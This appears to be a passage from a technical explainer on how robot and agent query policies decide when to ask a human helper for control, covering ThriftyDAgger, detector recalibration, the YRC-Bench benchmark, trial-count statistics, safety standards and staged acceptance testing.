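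With ThriftyDAgger, the number of requests is even less informative because the budget largely determines it. If the policy needs help on 5 percent of steps and the budget is 1 percent, the thresholds will still limit requests to roughly 1 percent of steps.

Success during training can also be misleading, because the person rescues attempts that the policy would have failed. Luo and colleagues make this point about HG-DAgger's training results. Designers therefore need to test the policy without help before they decide to stop answering its queries.

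ThriftyDAgger's results show how performance might suffer if a trained policy stops asking for help. In the ring task, the policy failed in 27 percent of trials on its own but in none of 20 trials with help. That help took 1.35 interventions per attempt, or about five for each failure avoided. On the surgical robot, it took about two for each failure avoided. The samples were small, but in these tests it was worthwhile to keep asking if a failure was worse than about five interventions.

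Under the cost rule, the agent should still ask the oracle wherever the retrained policy's remaining risk makes a query worthwhile. Retraining may reduce these situations to a few rather than eliminate them.

### A new policy needs a new detector

Retraining also changes what a failure detector should look for. A detector that reads the policy's internal activations may receive very different inputs from the new policy. Even if it still separates dangerous cases from safe ones equally well, its scores need to be converted to risk differently because failures are rarer. Suppose retraining cuts the share of dangerous cases from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases, an output of 0.9 corresponded to a 16 percent risk before retraining and corresponds to a 1.8 percent risk afterward. An agent that still used the old conversion would ask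 for help far too often.

Missed failures are a more serious problem. Retraining tends to remove the failures the oracle pointed out, which are also the ones the detector learned to recognise. The remaining failures may look different, and the detector may have seen few or no examples of them.

Blind-spot labels also go out of date when the policy changes, because they describe the old policy's choices. Designers can reuse more of the data if they record the oracle's recommended action as well as whether it accepted the agent's action. They can then compare the new policy's choices with the old recommendations.

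ThriftyDAgger updates its risk estimate after every episode, and Sirius-Fleet, Wan and colleagues' system for robot fleets, relaxes its alarm thresholds as the policies improve. If recalibrating a conformal threshold takes 50 successful runs and the new policy succeeds 80 percent of the time, the operator must supervise about 63 attempts after each update. It therefore makes sense to collect answers and retrain in batches, with a person watching the new policy until its detector is recalibrated.

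## Testing a query policy before relying on it

Recalibrating a detector restores a known false-alarm rate, but it doesn't show whether the policy, the query policy and the oracle together do better than the policy alone. To find out, operators have to test the whole system, and they need to decide beforehand what counts as doing better.

### What to measure

The main measure is the return on the real task minus the penalties for queries. It includes damage, delays and the oracle's mistakes, and testers can use it to compare the policy directly with an agent that never asks and one that always asks. A poor total doesn't show what to fix, so testers also need several other measures.

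| Measure | Definition | Possible repair if it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | Share of preventable failures in which the agent didn't ask in time | A lower threshold or a better signal |
| Needless queries | Share of queries in which the agent would have succeeded alone | A higher threshold or more training for the policy |
| Warning time | Time between the query and the last moment when help could prevent the failure | Asking earlier, slowing down or a faster oracle |
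| Peak demand | Largest number of queries waiting at once | More staff or a better fallback |

Missed failures and needless queries are hard to count because testers see what happens either with the oracle's help or without it, but not both. In a simulator, they can restore the saved state and run the task from there twice, once with help and once without. On hardware, they can leave a random tenth of the queries unanswered in tasks where a mistake is harmless, and count how often the agent succeeds anyway.

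Asking people to judge afterwards whether a query was necessary is less reliable. Danesh and colleagues decided against using human judgment as the standard for their benchmark because people and AI agents represent a task differently and a person can't easily tell when the agent needs help.

### A better detector can make a worse system

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs would fail without help. A failure loses 500 points and a query loses 5, and the oracle needs five seconds to respond. One monitor detects 45 of the failures two seconds before they happen. Another detects 30 of them ten seconds before they happen. Each monitor also raises 95 false alarms.

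The monitor with the short warning has better precision and recall, but its queries come too late to prevent any failures. The system loses 25,000 points to failures and 700 to queries, which is worse than never asking. With the other monitor, it loses 10,000 points to the 20 undetected failures and 625 to queries. Testers should therefore compare a monitor's warning time with the oracle's slowest responses.

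Queries also change which situations the agent meets next, so a test on recorded runs can't predict the return. In the Catcher experiments, for example, more accurate blind-spot labels led to lower reward. Wan and colleagues found three ways in the literature to validate robot monitors and reward models: comparing their scores with human labels, measuring the policy that results from training on them, and searching for inputs on which the score is wrong. Comparing scores with labels is the easiest to do on old recordings, but it doesn't test timing or the oracle.

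### A benchmark for query policies

*YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, provides a common test for query policies. YRC stands for "yield and request control". As in the earlier version, the query policy decides at each step whether the novice or the expert acts.

Developers have to build the query policy without access to the expert or the test tasks. A team with a finished simulator policy and no real-world feedback is in the same position. Even during the test, the query policy never receives information about how the expert decides.

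The benchmark covers 19 simulated environments: three small grid mazes, eleven video games with computer-generated levels, and five tasks for a robot arm. The test tasks differ from the training tasks in size, difficulty or appearance. In one maze, the novice learns to find a key and open a door on a 5-by-5 grid and then has to do it on an 8-by-8 grid. The arm has to handle objects with new shapes and colours. For the mazes and games, the experts are policies trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks, and for the arm they are hand-written programs. Unlike remote operators, all these experts respond at once and never get tired.

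### One score for many query costs

A query policy that does well when the penalty for asking for help is small may do badly when it is large. The benchmark therefore measures the average return at several values of α, the penalty for one expert step as a fraction of the expert's average reward per step, and computes the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose the expert earns 100 points in 100 steps, so each step it takes in the novice's place lowers the score by α points. The table compares four invented query policies, assuming every episode lasts 100 steps.

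| Query policy | Return at α = 0 | At α = 0.1 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Never asks | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Asks at random on half the steps | 75 | 70 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Asks on a well-chosen fifth of the steps | 85 | 83 | 75 | 65 | 75 |

The well-chosen queries give the largest area, but always asking is better if α, the penalty for asking, is below about 0.19. Always asking and asking at random have the same area, even though their returns differ by at least 20 points at each end of the range of α. The area is useful for comparing methods when the penalty is unknown. An operator who knows the penalty should compare the returns at that value.

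Danesh and colleagues use six values of α, with 1,600 test episodes at each. To estimate the uncertainty, they randomly draw 256 of the episodes for each value, compute the area, and repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the results measures how much the area varies by chance with the test episodes, but not how much it would change if someone trained the same kind of query policy again.

### Rehearsing with a weakened novice

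Most methods produce several candidate query policies, such as the same confidence score with different thresholds, and developers have to pick one before they see the test. Danesh and colleagues choose by running a practice version of the test with substitutes.

| Role | In the real test | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The trained policy | A weakened version of it |
| Expert | An oracle the developers can't use yet | The trained policy |
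| Tasks | Unfamiliar test tasks | The training tasks |

The trained policy can serve as the expert because it has mastered the training tasks. The weakened novice gets half as much training for the mazes and games, and learns from 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot arm.

To set a threshold, the developers run the weakened novice 64 times and record its confidence scores. In the rehearsal, they test every tenth percentile of these scores, from the lowest score to the highest, as a candidate threshold. They then use the threshold with the highest average reward in the real test.

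Ideally, the weakened novice should do as badly on the training tasks as the original novice does on the test tasks. To save computation, Danesh and colleagues accepted looser matches. The weakened novice's return could be up to five times the original novice's return on the test tasks, but no more than half its return on the training tasks. For example, if a policy scores 80 in simulation and 30 on the real system, a weakened version that scores 40 in simulation is acceptable. Developers therefore need some supervised trials to estimate how well the policy does on the real system without help.

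A weakened novice may also fail for different reasons than the deployed agent. Its mistakes come from too little practice, so it is probably often unsure when it makes them, whereas the car that mistakes an ambulance for a van is confident. A threshold that works for the weakened novice could therefore fail to make the car ask for help, and testers would not see the problem in rehearsal.

### Twenty-three methods and no winner

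In the first version of the study, from February 2025, Danesh and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 2,600 query policies. They compared 23 methods:

- four simple rules, which always ask, never ask, toss a fair coin at each step, or ask at random with a probability chosen in the rehearsal;
- five confidence scores computed from the novice's outputs, including its highest action probability and its entropy;
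- a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, with seven combinations of inputs;
- reinforcement learning, with the same seven combinations.

The reinforcement learning methods were trained with the real expert on the test tasks, which the benchmark's rules forbid. They are a reference for how good a query policy can be, and the other 16 methods are the actual competitors.

No competitor had the largest area in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Methods tuned in the rehearsal did best in 14 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule such as always asking did at least as well. Asking at random with a tuned probability did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments, possibly because an occasional expert action frees a stuck novice regardless of when it comes.

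In two mazes and a climbing game, the best competitors came close to the reference. In the maze with lava, for instance, the dangerous moves were also the ones the novice was unsure about. On the robot-arm tasks, even the weakest reference policy performed much better than the best competitor.

| Robot-arm task | Lead of the weakest reference policy over the best competitor |
|---|---|
| Packing pairs of objects | 13.7% |
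| Separating piles | At least 20.9% |
| Assembling kits | At least 30.7% |
| Putting a block in a bowl | At least 35.1% |
| Stacking a pyramid | At least 40.3% |

To find out why, Danesh and colleagues replaced the parts of the best competitor one at a time. Choosing among its candidates in the real test conditions instead of in the rehearsal helped little, except in two games. Replacing the candidates with ones from reinforcement learning brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that choosing by rehearsal usually works well, but that the candidates are all poor because a threshold on a single score can't express a complicated rule for when to ask.

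However, the replacement candidates had two advantages. They were neural networks, which can express complicated rules, and they had practised with the real expert on the test tasks. Some of the gain may come from that practice, which a team can't get without an oracle. Training the same networks in the rehearsal would help separate the effect of the practice from that of the networks. The benchmark allows this, but Danesh and colleagues leave it to future work.

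The evidence also makes the rehearsal look somewhat better than it is. Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they couldn't produce a suitable weakened novice, and they report that the rehearsal did poorly in many of those. They ran the novelty detector with default settings throughout, so its results are weak evidence about novelty detection in general.

The reference policies did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they received the raw observations as well as, or instead of, the novice's internal computations. Danesh and colleagues suggest that a policy trained only to act alone doesn't develop an easily readable signal of its uncertainty. A query policy that receives the raw observations is therefore worth testing before one that uses only the novice's confidence.

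### How many clean trials are enough

For a physical system, the number of trials limits what any test can show. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes the chance equal to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

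If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 percent. Reaching the same bound takes 473 trials if one fails and 628 if two fail. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures.

The share of missed failures is harder to estimate, because only runs that would fail without help count towards it. If 2 percent of runs would fail without help, 1,000 runs contain about 20 such cases. A query policy that catches all 20 could still miss up to 14 percent of failures in the long run. To show that it misses fewer than 5 percent, it has to catch 59 failures out of 59, which would take about 3,000 ordinary runs.

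These bounds assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Suppose ten robots each run 30 of the 300 trials, and outcomes on the same robot have a correlation of 0.1. The trials then carry about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 4 percent. The trials also have to include the situations that matter, but 300 ordinary encounters with large white vehicles would probably include no ambulance.

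Repeated testing weakens the evidence too. A system that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If developers test ten versions with this failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. They should therefore fix the number of trials beforehand and report every attempt.

### What safety standards require

Safety standards for vehicles and robots focus on what the machine does without help. SAE International's J3016 (2021) defines the levels of driving automation but contains no tests. It distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice, from remote driving. A Level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when asked, but a Level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as being stopped at the side of the road, without anyone's help.

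UN Regulation No. 157 (2021), on automated lane keeping, applies to cars with a driver on board. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the request. For industrial robots, ISO 10218 (revised in 2025) requires a protective stop and a separate emergency stop. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe, but it doesn't set pass marks.

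None of the four sets a maximum for how often a query policy may fail to ask for help or how often a remote helper may answer wrongly, so a manufacturer has to choose those limits and defend them.

### An acceptance procedure for a physical system

A machine has to stay safe until its query is answered, so testing can begin with the fallback. Testers cut the connection during each phase of a task and check what the machine does. They can write the requirement for the fallback as a formal rule that a program checks against the logs. Wan and colleagues describe rules of this kind that give a positive score if the machine meets the requirement and a negative score if it doesn't. If a delivery robot has to stop within 10 seconds of an unanswered query, stopping after 7 seconds scores 3 and stopping after 12 scores −2. If scores keep landing just above zero, testers can see that the machine is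 close to violating the requirement before it does.

The next step is *shadow running*, in which the robot does its normal work under close supervision and the query policy records when it would have asked for help, without sending any queries. Suppose a supervisor steps in during 25 of 2,000 tasks. The query policy would have asked in time in 19 of those 25, but also in 180 tasks that went well, so about 90 percent of its queries would have been needless. If each query loses 5 points and each failure loses 500, the policy would still be worth having, because its 199 queries would lose 995 points and the 19 failures would have lost 9,500.

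The estimate of missed failures is much less certain. Six misses out of 25 are compatible with a true share between 9 and 45 percent. Some of the supervisor's interventions were probably unnecessary, and the supervisor may also have overlooked problems. Shadow running also can't be used to assess the quality of the oracle's answers, because the oracle doesn't give any during it.

Testers introduce mismatches on purpose because waiting for enough natural failures would take too long. They can wax part of the floor, add a payload, delay the motor commands or cover part of the camera. To reveal perceptual aliasing, some trials must use pairs of situations that look the same to the robot but need different actions, such as two identical boxes, one bolted to the floor. The people who set the thresholds shouldn't know which mismatches to expect, and testers should mix in ordinary trials so that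 the helpers don't expect trouble every time.

These trials measure how often the system misses each kind of problem. Its failure rate in use also depends on how common each problem is. If the system misses 20 percent of slippery floors and 1 task in 500 involves one, it will miss a slippery floor in 0.04 percent of tasks.

Some mismatches are too dangerous to stage with a real robot. VeoEval, one of the systems in Wan and colleagues' survey, runs robot policies inside a video-generating model under normal, unfamiliar and adversarial conditions, and a person judges each result. This is safe and fairly cheap, but if the generated video shows a success where the real robot would have failed, the policy looks better than it is.

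Testers should also stress-test the oracle. They can make the whole fleet ask for help within the same minute, as nearly happened during the San Francisco blackout, and then delay some answers, drop others and insert wrong ones. They should measure the longest wait and check whether waiting machines block each other or emergency crews. Simulated helpers with controlled faults can cover more combinations than a staffed exercise. B-Pref, a benchmark in the same survey, uses simulated teachers of this kind to test learning from human preferences.

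After that, the operator can release the system in stages, starting with a few machines on tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse. Each stage needs a fixed number of tasks and a rule for returning to the previous stage. If the target is one failure per 1,000 tasks, a system that meets it has less than a 4 percent chance of failing at least twice in 300 tasks, so two failures are a good reason to go back. Few companies can run 30,000 supervised trials beforehand, so low failure rates can usually be confirmed only in service.

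Developers need to test again after any change to the policy, the sensors, the thresholds or the oracle's tools. They can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of trials that includes every past failure and every introduced mismatch. They also need fresh trials, since a policy can improve on a familiar set without improving elsewhere.
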